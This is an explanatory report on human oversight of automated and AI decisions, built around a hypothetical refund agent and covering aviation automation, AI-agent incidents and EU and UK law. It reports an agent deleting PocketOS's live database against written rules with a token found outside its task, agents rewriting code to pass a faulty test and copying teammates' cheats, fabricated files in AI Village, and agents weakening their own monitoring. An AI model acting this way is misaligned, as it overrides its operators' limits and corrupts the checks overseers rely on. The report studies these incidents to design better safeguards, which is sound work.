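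Testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the 3/n rule used for the refund audits, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.18%, and conditions in service may differ from those in the tests. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, says in *Auto GCAS* that it has saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Neither page has a date, so the total may now be higher.

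The counts come from organisations that developed the system, and they don't include unnecessary activations or crashes it failed to prevent. But individual rescues of unconscious pilots are persuasive, because it is hard to see what else could have saved the aircraft. Popular Science reports two such cases in 2020. The U.S. Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in 2026, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

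Auto GCAS mainly takes control when a pilot doesn't respond, and a conscious pilot can override it. MCAS, however, kept acting after the pilots had clearly responded. Organisations can use the same distinction. An automatic stop when nobody answers an alert needs less justification than software that repeatedly reverses a reviewer's decision.

### When the machine should prevail

The three systems suggest four conditions for giving a machine priority:

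| Condition | TCAS | Original MCAS | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensing | Doesn't rely on the controller's radar | Relied on one sensor, with no cross-check | Doesn't rely on the pilot's senses |
| Narrow trigger | Acts 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach | One false reading could activate it far from any real danger | Acts when a crash is imminent |
| Short intervention | Ends when the conflict does | Could repeat after each response from the pilots | Returns control after the recovery |
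| Operators know about it | Crews knew, but had contradictory rules | The Lion Air manual and training left it out | Warns the pilot first |

Three systems are too few to show that these conditions are sufficient. At Überlingen, TCAS met the first three conditions but couldn't prevent the collision, because people disagreed about whether it took priority and the controller didn't know it had acted. Everyone who can affect the outcome needs to follow the same rule and know when the machine has intervened.

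At the retailer, the check for duplicate refunds meets the conditions well. It uses payment records instead of the agent's reasoning, blocks only a second refund for the same item, and affects only that payment. If staff know about it, reviewers don't need a general right to overrule it. An AI model that judges whether a customer's photograph looks genuine meets the conditions less well. It may miss the same things as the agent, especially if both use the same underlying model, and "looks genuine" is a vague trigger. A reviewer who has examined the parcel should be able to overrule it.

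Defenders of final human authority can argue that nobody can foresee every case when writing a rule. If a strike closes the warehouse, nobody scans the returned parcels, and the automated check blocks refunds to every honest customer who has posted one. Legitimacy also matters, because a customer with good evidence should be able to reach someone who can act on it, rather than an employee who can only repeat the automated refusal.

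But a person with an unrestricted override can bring back the mistakes the check was meant to prevent. Overrides are most tempting under pressure, for example when an angry customer is on the phone and approving a refund would end the call. Automation bias doesn't prevent this, because the reviewer is rejecting the machine's answer, perhaps for a bad reason.

The retailer can keep people in charge without letting every employee waive every rule. A reviewer may be unable to release a refund blocked as a duplicate, but the panel can change the duplicate rule the next day after looking at more than one case. This works for refunds because a day's delay does limited harm. Where a wrongful block could be dangerous, someone on duty needs the power to make an exception immediately.

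### Rules that users can't waive

Claude Code's auto mode combines several of these approaches. A specific request from the user or a written exception can lift its classifier's "soft" denials, but not its "hard" denials. The built-in hard denial covers sending data, such as code or passwords, outside the organisation. Anthropic says a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

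The user can therefore still proceed, but not by casually telling the agent to go ahead. The extra step makes a hasty approval less likely. However, the rule's strength depends on how tightly leaving auto mode is restricted. Anthropic lets administrators use central settings, which users can't override, to disable the mode that skips permission checks. Even in that mode, a command to delete the user's home directory still triggers a prompt, which Anthropic calls a "circuit breaker against model error".

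Who can edit the rules matters as much as what the rules forbid. According to Anthropic, users can add to the rules in a company's central settings but can't remove them. However, they can add an exception that lifts one of the company's soft denials. A user who writes a personal list of hard denials without including the defaults also removes the built-in rule on sending data. A company that wants an absolute limit should therefore put it in the central permission settings, which block the action before it reaches the classifier.

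The classifier also ignores auto-mode rules stored in a project's folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise grant itself permissions. The retailer should likewise keep the refund agent's limits out of any file a customer can edit.

### Temporary overrides

The rules that followed Überlingen are a good model for overrides in an office: depart from the normal instructions as little as possible, tell the others involved and return to normal promptly. At the retailer, a reviewer who overrules the gate should release one refund, not switch off the check. The software should record the reviewer's name, the reason and the evidence. Different blocks need different rules:

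| What blocked the refund | Who can overrule it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| No warehouse scan | One reviewer | One order, with the courier's proof of delivery; expires after 24 hours |
| An AI model doubts the photograph | One reviewer | One order, after examining the original photograph or the parcel |
| The item already has a refund | Nobody, unless the panel changes the rule | Staff can correct a false payment record, and the gate then checks the claim again |
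| The spending breaker has tripped | Two members of the panel | Refunds restart gradually, with the breaker still on |

For larger refunds, the retailer could require two reviewers to agree before overruling the gate. If both had the error rates used earlier and judged independently, they would release about four of the 25 bad refunds the gate caught each hour, compared with ten for a single reviewer.

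A cancelled payment also has to stay cancelled. If a reviewer stops a refund and the agent submits it again five seconds later, the reviewer has the same problem as the pilots fighting MCAS. The payment system should reject any further attempt to refund that order until a person reopens it.

A warehouse strike may justify suspending the scan check for many orders at once. This changes the limits, so it needs the panel's approval and an expiry date. Suppose the scan check normally stops ten bad $40 refunds an hour. If everyone forgets to turn it back on for a week after the strike, the retailer loses $67,200. With an automatic expiry, the check resumes unless someone makes a new case for suspending it.

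Organisations can also use the recorded reasons to find out when a check needs fixing. If reviewers overrule the gate 50 times in a week and 40 of the records mention a missing scan, the warehouse probably has a problem with its scanners. If one reviewer made most of the overrides, an auditor should look at those cases before the panel relaxes the rule for everyone.

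## How do these arrangements fail?

The retailer's two-hour hold protects only the refunds that go through it. If the payment company also offers a way to send money without the hold, an agent that finds it can pay out immediately. A gap like this let a coding agent delete a small company's database in April 2026.

### PocketOS and the missing delay

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud-hosting company. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes how the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a problem with its login details on Friday 24 April while doing a routine task in a test version of the system. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. That volume held the live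 database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used Railway's API, the interface through which other software sends commands, where deletion was immediate and permanent. According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the API had always carried out any command that came with valid credentials because customers' automated scripts relied on this behaviour.

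The agent found those credentials, an access token that works like a password for software, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says Railway never warned him that it could also delete data. He says every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace or project, but accepts that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens mainly restrict where an agent can act, rather than what it can do there, so a token for the live project might still have let the agent delete the live data.

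PocketOS had told the agent in writing not to run destructive commands unless asked, but this did not prevent the deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. An explanation that an agent produces after the event is weak evidence of why it acted.

Railway stored PocketOS's ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, so the agent deleted both. The latest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday, the rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

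Railway also had "disaster backups" at another site, but the deletion had made them look unavailable on the dashboard. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once its chief executive and Crane were in touch on Sunday. Most of the delay therefore came from reaching someone who could arrange the restoration.

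Railway now delays deletions through the API by the same 48 hours, and it delays the deletion of backups too. This is a good fix because it works no matter who sends the command or why, but it depends on someone noticing within 48 hours. PocketOS noticed immediately because its customers' systems stopped working, but a company might not open an old archive for months.

Crane would also require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. An agent can type a name, so only the text message or email would meet that requirement, and only if the agent can't read the messages. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's newer connection for AI tools, but overstates its safety by claiming that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". The agent at PocketOS used a legitimate command for a bad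 reason, and it could do the same with any approved tool that deletes things.

The retailer can look for similar gaps by listing every way that money can leave. An invented list might look like this:

| Path | $200 limit | Check against company records | Two-hour hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's refund tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The payment company's website, which staff use | Yes | No | Yes |
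| The payment company's API, with a key left over from an old script | No | No | No |
| Store credit | No | Yes | No |

The path in the third row is the most dangerous, and the retailer may not know it exists until someone searches for old keys. Cancelling the key closes that path. The retailer should also set its limits where every card refund has to pass, such as in its account with the payment company, instead of in each tool separately.

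### Amazon's disputed outages

The facts of the PocketOS case are mostly agreed. Amazon and the press disagree about two sets of incidents, one in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and the other in March 2026 on Amazon's shopping website.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AWS system had been down for 13 hours in December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to GeekWire's coverage of the report, Amazon says the disruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it.

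The March outages were much larger. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents in one week, including one that left shoppers unable to check out or see prices for six hours. NDTV, citing Business Insider's report on internal documents, says one of them, on 2 March, led to about 120,000 lost orders and another, on 5 March, led to 6.3 million. Amazon published a second rebuttal that month.

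| Question | Press reports | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the December disruption? | Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | Someone had set up access permissions wrongly, which could happen with any tool |
| Did AI tools cause a second AWS outage? | Yes, according to the Financial Times | No, the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon |
| Did AI contribute to the March outages? | An internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and someone then deleted the line | Only one incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
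| Did Amazon add new sign-off rules? | For 90 days, changes to about 335 critical systems need two reviewers | It added no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools |

The two answers in the last row may both be true, because Amazon's denial concerns engineers who use AI tools, while the reported measures apply to certain systems whether or not an engineer used AI to write the change. Besides the two reviews, engineers reportedly must document each change in an approval tool and use automated checks that enforce Amazon's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction". Amazon acknowledges that it had also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live AWS systems after the December incident.

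It is hard to tell how much AI contributed. The Financial Times relied on unnamed employees and internal documents, and Amazon sells Kiro to customers, so it has a reason to blame something else. But the two sides agree that safeguards were too weak. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs two people's approval to make changes, but that in December it was working with its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. For one of the March incidents, Amazon says its systems allowed an engineer's error "to have broader impact than it should have". Narrower permissions and better barriers between systems would have limited the damage whether the mistake was Kiro's or a person's.

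Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage by hand, but agents can make many more changes. If one change in 1,000 causes an outage, a team that makes 200 changes a month has an outage about every five months. If agents raise the number of changes to 1,000 a month, the team has about one outage a month, even though each change is as safe as before.

The biggest outage resembles the one at PocketOS. According to documents that NDTV describes, someone deployed the 5 March change without going through the formal documentation and approval process. Amazon already had this safeguard, but a change could reach the live system without it.

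In the incident that Amazon links to AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer could have checked the advice but apparently didn't compare it with a more reliable source. At the retailer, an outdated page about returns could mislead both the refund agent and a gate that reads the same page, in which case a second approval would add very little.

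### Checks that miss the same things

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of bad refunds. If their misses are independent, both miss the same refund only 1% of the time (10% of 10%). If they tend to miss the same refunds, the joint figure is higher. With m as each check's miss rate and r as the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical), the share that gets past both is:

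m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With a correlation of 0.5, that is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The table applies the formula to the 720 bad refunds, of $40 each, that the agent tries to pay each day.

| Correlation | Chance that the second check misses what the first missed | Bad refunds that get past both | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | $288 |
| 0.25 | 32.5% | 3.25% | $936 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5.5% | $1,584 |
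| 1 | 100% | 10% | $2,880 |

Adding more checks may not solve the problem. If 5% of a retailer's bad refunds come with a forged warehouse scan that every check accepts, and each check misses about 5.3% of the rest, a single check misses 10% of all bad refunds. Two checks together miss 5.3% and three miss 5.0%, but no number of similar checks can get below 5%. The retailer would do better to find out how people forge the scans.

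A less accurate check can therefore be the better addition. If the first check misses 10% of bad refunds and the second independently misses 20%, only 2% get past both, compared with 5.5% when the second misses 10% but its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's.

In Anthropic's experiment, described earlier, the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so combining the two would have raised detection from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The testers added so little mainly because they blocked few dangerous commands of any kind. But they would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch.

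In the earlier comparison of rules for settling disagreements, about two bad refunds an hour got through when either the gate or a reviewer could stop a refund. That figure assumed their mistakes were independent. If the reviewer's detection rate instead falls on the gate's misses in the same proportion as the testers' did, from 59.6% to about 23%, about four an hour would get through. Commands and refunds are very different, so this shows only how sensitive the result is to the assumption of independence.

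AI models may be especially likely to make the same mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, cites a comparison of more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement could be chance if the questions had only a few possible answers, but the finding is still a reason not to treat agreement between two models as strong confirmation.

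Different models can also fail together if they share information. The same report describes a mid-2025 incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a convincing name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Today's models are much more capable, but a false entry in a shared file could still mislead them if they have no other source to check it against.

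### How cheating spreads

Agents can also learn from one another how to get past a check. One way to do so is reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of learning in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

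Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions prohibited changing the tests or writing code to fit them, and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

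In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that could read a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, 33% cheated, although the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of the increase to one sentence given to the agents, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with four of 68 agents in teams that did not receive it.

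Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The next table covers cases where the record showed that the cheat had been rejected, or where the reviewer rejected it. The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
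| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, followed by a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had read and, in nearly every case, rejected | 34% |

The last row is a warning against relying on a gate alone. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it cheated too. Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be right. The "accepted" label could act as permission, which a rejection removes. The code itself also shows a method that passes the test, and agents can still see that method after a rejection.

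Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the agents moved on to a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 cheated.

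Smaller experiments also gave mixed results on new tasks. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new session may therefore remove most of the effect, at least for short programming tasks.

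Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning from an honest agent in the team's chat reduced that number to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. In another experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat was unlabelled.

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The choice of model therefore matters, but Vaid tested only one Claude model and cites another 2026 study in which an earlier version of Claude copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The experiments also used only programming tasks with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They show that cheating can spread quickly under these conditions, but they don't measure how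 often it does in ordinary business use.

Less is certain about real incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that used exploits suggested by other agents on a message board. The agents that found the board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the others influenced them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to supervise them.

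A refund department could create similar conditions by accident. During the warehouse strike described earlier, nobody scans parcels, so the gate blocks honest refunds just as the faulty test rejected correct code. One agent might then enter the scan number from a different order and get the payment through. If the agents share a record of successful refunds, others may copy this and keep doing it on false claims after the strike. In one of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. A gate with many false alarms may therefore give agents a reason to work around it, as well as annoying customers.

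The retailer should therefore give agents a way to report checks that seem wrong, and should fix faulty ones quickly. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For refunds, the hidden test could compare the scan number with the warehouse's own list of orders, which the agent can't see or edit. Removing rejected tricks from the shared record also seems sensible, although Vaid hasn't tested whether this stops them spreading.

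### Agents that belong to someone else

The retailer can make these changes because it controls its own agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three situations by who governs the agents, and the retailer could face all three.

| Who governs the agents | Example at the retailer | What the retailer can do |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Its refund agent asks its own photograph checker for help | Change, monitor or stop either agent |
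| Several organisations, under shared rules | A courier's agent confirms deliveries under a contract | Control its own agent, and rely on the contract and shared systems for the other |
| Nobody governs them all | A customer's personal AI agent submits a claim | Check everything, and assume the other agent may be hostile |

An organisation can move from the first situation to the third without changing anything itself. The retailer may have built its agent to deal with people, but customers can start sending their own agents to claim refunds. Few people would have the patience to try hundreds of versions of a story, but these agents could do it at almost no cost.

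Undoing a mistake also becomes harder once it involves another company. If the refund agent sends a customer's address to the wrong courier, the retailer can delete its own copy but not the courier's. The report recommends that companies agree in advance on a period in which either side can cancel a transaction, and on a joint response to data leaks. Neither measure guarantees that the other company deletes the data.

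These arrangements can also fail when permissions change during a task. In one of the report's invented examples, a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on computer hardware, then corrects the limit to the intended $10,000. The agent checked its authority only when negotiations began, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The retailer would have the same problem if its panel lowered the refund limit to $100 at noon but the payment system still used the limit from when the agent started work that morning. The payment system should look up the current limit before every payment.

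Stopping one agent may not stop the agents it has started. If the refund agent divides a backlog among five helpers and the retailer shuts down only the main agent, the helpers could keep paying claims. The report recommends passing a shutdown on to every helper and giving each one a time limit in case that fails. The retailer could also have the payment system reject payments from all the agents at once, which would work even if the retailer had lost track of how many were running.

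The report describes possible controls but does not test them, and it acknowledges that public data on agent failures are scarce. Companies rarely publish the small failures they catch internally, so dramatic cases like PocketOS's are probably a poor guide to which failures are most common.

### Keeping the checks separate

The refund agent should have its own credentials that allow only refunds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises against letting agents share an account or use a person's login, as Kiro reportedly did. Separate credentials limit what each agent can do and show afterwards which agent acted. They also let the retailer cancel one agent's access without stopping the gate. The gate needs its own login, which should let it read orders and block payments but not send them. These protections fail if someone leaves a more powerful key where the agent can find it,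 so the retailer should regularly search the agent's files for keys and make each key expire quickly.

If the gate uses an AI model, it makes sense to choose a different one from the agent's. Given the 60% figure, this will probably help only partly, and a different model may also be worse at the job. Giving the gate different information probably helps more. A second model that reads the same customer message can be misled by the same false claim, but a fixed rule that checks the courier's delivery record can't. As with human reviewers, each model should also answer before it sees the others' answers.

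Agents also shouldn't be able to change the records that reviewers use to check them. If the refund agent writes its own log, it can record that it examined a photograph it never opened. Instead, the photograph store should record each time the agent opens a file, and the payment company should record each payment. The retailer can then keep copies where the agent can't edit or delete them. Some logs are tamper-evident, meaning anyone can detect later changes. An entry in such a log could still have been false when it was written, so someone has to compare the log with the bank statement.

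Finally, the retailer has to test the checks regularly, both separately and together. It can measure how often two checks miss the same thing by planting bad claims, as long as each check judges every claim without seeing the other's verdict. Suppose the retailer plants 200 bad claims, and the gate and the reviewers each miss 20. If their misses are independent, only about two claims should get past both. If 11 do, the correlation between their misses is about 0.5, and the second check is much less useful than it looks. At two minutes a claim, reviewers would spend less than seven hours on the test.

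Testing the paths is even quicker. An employee can use the agent's credentials to attempt a $201 refund to a test card by every path on the retailer's list, then repeat the attempt with any old keys they find. If a refund goes through, that path is missing a limit. The retailer should repeat the test whenever it adds a tool or changes payment company, and should also restore a backup to a spare system each time. PocketOS didn't discover that its latest usable backup was three months old until it needed one.

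## Who answers for a decision that nobody reviewed?

An agent deleted PocketOS's database using a token that the founder had created and an interface that Railway had designed, and only Railway could restore the data. The question of who was responsible has several answers because it can mean who caused the harm, who was responsible for the process, who is legally liable or who can correct the result.

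The answers can differ even in a small case. Suppose someone at the retailer's warehouse forgets to scan a returned coat, the agent refuses the customer's $180 refund, and no employee sees the claim.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who or what caused the refusal? | The missed scan, and an agent that treated a missing scan as a missing coat |
| Who is responsible for the process? | The head of customer service, as accountable owner |
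| Who is legally liable? | The retailer, which owes the customer $180 |
| Who can correct the result? | A reviewer who has the authority to accept the courier's proof of delivery |

If the retailer only disciplines the warehouse worker, the next missed scan will have the same effect. Putting the customer through to an employee who can apologise but can't pay doesn't correct the mistake either.

### The airline and its chatbot

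Legal liability is often the easiest of the four to settle. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the same website ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

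One small-claims decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and this chatbot only gave information, but a company should probably be no less liable for an agent that also moves money. The award compensated only one customer, so someone at the airline still had to find out whether the chatbot had given others the same answer, which is part of being responsible for the process.

### The moral crumple zone

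Blame doesn't always fall on whoever is legally liable. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how it can fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control over the system. Elish compares the human operator, who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and early headlines blamed human error. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the accident began. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes,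 but points out that "human error" usually means the operator's error, not the designer's or manager's.

Rules can create a crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system's failure, before anything goes wrong. Under the US certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover itself leads to a crash, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the crew, who stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but American news coverage focused on the pilots.

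The retailer could do something similar by accident. Its policy requires a reviewer to approve every refund above $200, and a manager sets a target of two minutes a case. When a forged receipt gets through, the record shows the reviewer's name but not the manager's. Reviewers miss many errors under such conditions, so the manager should answer for the overall miss rate, and the reviewer for cases where they had the time and information to do better.

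Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The case is a reason to investigate before blaming anyone, although Elish compares only a few cases and studies public blame, not court decisions.

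### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has two main articles on human oversight, and both apply only to "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these systems include AI used in credit assessment, employment and education. Refunds aren't on the Act's list, so neither article would normally apply to the retailer's agent.

Article 14 covers design. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

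- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

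Neither article requires a person to approve every decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for police and border authorities. For other high-risk systems, oversight has to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so under this Act a bank could let an AI decide loans while trained staff monitor it.

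These duties don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same two dates for the deployers' duties. The original date for the listed uses was August 2026.

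### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to reach a human, give their point of view and contest the decision.

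In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice had to decide who makes an automated decision when two companies are involved. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender negative information about a woman known as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and for the removal of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her credit score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

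The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases. A narrower reading would also have left a gap in protection, because SCHUFA had the information that OQ needed but would have had no duty under the automated-decision rules to explain it. That duty might instead have fallen on a lender without the information.

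This makes it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by describing its AI as an adviser. If the retailer bought fraud scores from another company and refused nearly everyone with a high score, the scoring company might legally be the one making the decision. The ruling didn't ban credit scoring, and it left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

A wrongly refused $40 refund may not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply in most cases, although a customer could argue that the refusal affects a legal right under the sales contract. A refused loan is a clearer case, because the GDPR's introduction gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

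The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise between member states had dropped the change.

### The UK's different default

The UK has made automated decisions easier to use. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK version of Article 22 with new rules that took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

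The Act's *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* requires organisations to tell people about significant automated decisions and to let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that the bill removed the existing right to meaningful human involvement, except for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

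The three laws therefore demand a person at different points:

| Law | Where it demands a person | What it allows without prior human approval |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Overseeing the system while it is in use; two people before anyone acts on a biometric match | Individual decisions, if overseers can monitor, override and stop the system |
| GDPR, for significant decisions | Taking a real part in the decision, unless an exception applies; on request afterwards if one does | Decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent |
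| UK rules since February 2026, for significant decisions | On request afterwards; stricter rules for especially sensitive data | Most other decisions, with the four safeguards |

A bank that operates in both places may have to follow all three.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

An organisation can't avoid the rules on solely automated decisions by having an employee click "approve". In UK law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public bodies, says human review must be timely, meaningful and competent. It adds that decisions outside Article 22 may still need human review under other rules.

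Nobody has a precise test for whether human oversight is "meaningful". *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed official guidance, which suggests three elements: the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands how it works and considers all the relevant information. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, goes further in guidance that isn't a legal interpretation. It defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the system's decisions, and recommends that organisations treat a system as automated by default if its operators rely heavily on its advice.

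Authority is the easiest element to check. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS reports that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Some guidance suggests that reviewers who agree with the system too often aren't meaningfully involved. Frequent agreement is a useful warning sign, but a poor basis for a rule, because it may only mean that the system is good, and reviewers who want to look independent would then have to reject good decisions.

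The UK government can define meaningful involvement through regulations. The parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), already require anyone judging whether a person was meaningfully involved in reconsidering a decision to consider how far the new conclusion came from profiling. Profiling means automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. An appeal reviewer who just runs the same score again would probably not count as meaningfully involved.

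### Green's objection to human oversight rules

Green doubts that better definitions would solve the problem. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for meaningful human involvement. He argues that the evidence doesn't support any of these approaches, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

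His second objection would apply even if reviewers were better. A promise of human oversight can make a flawed system look safe enough to use. Its owners can then praise the technology when it works and blame the operator when it fails. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but the department's leaders had chosen to give detectives a tool that the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

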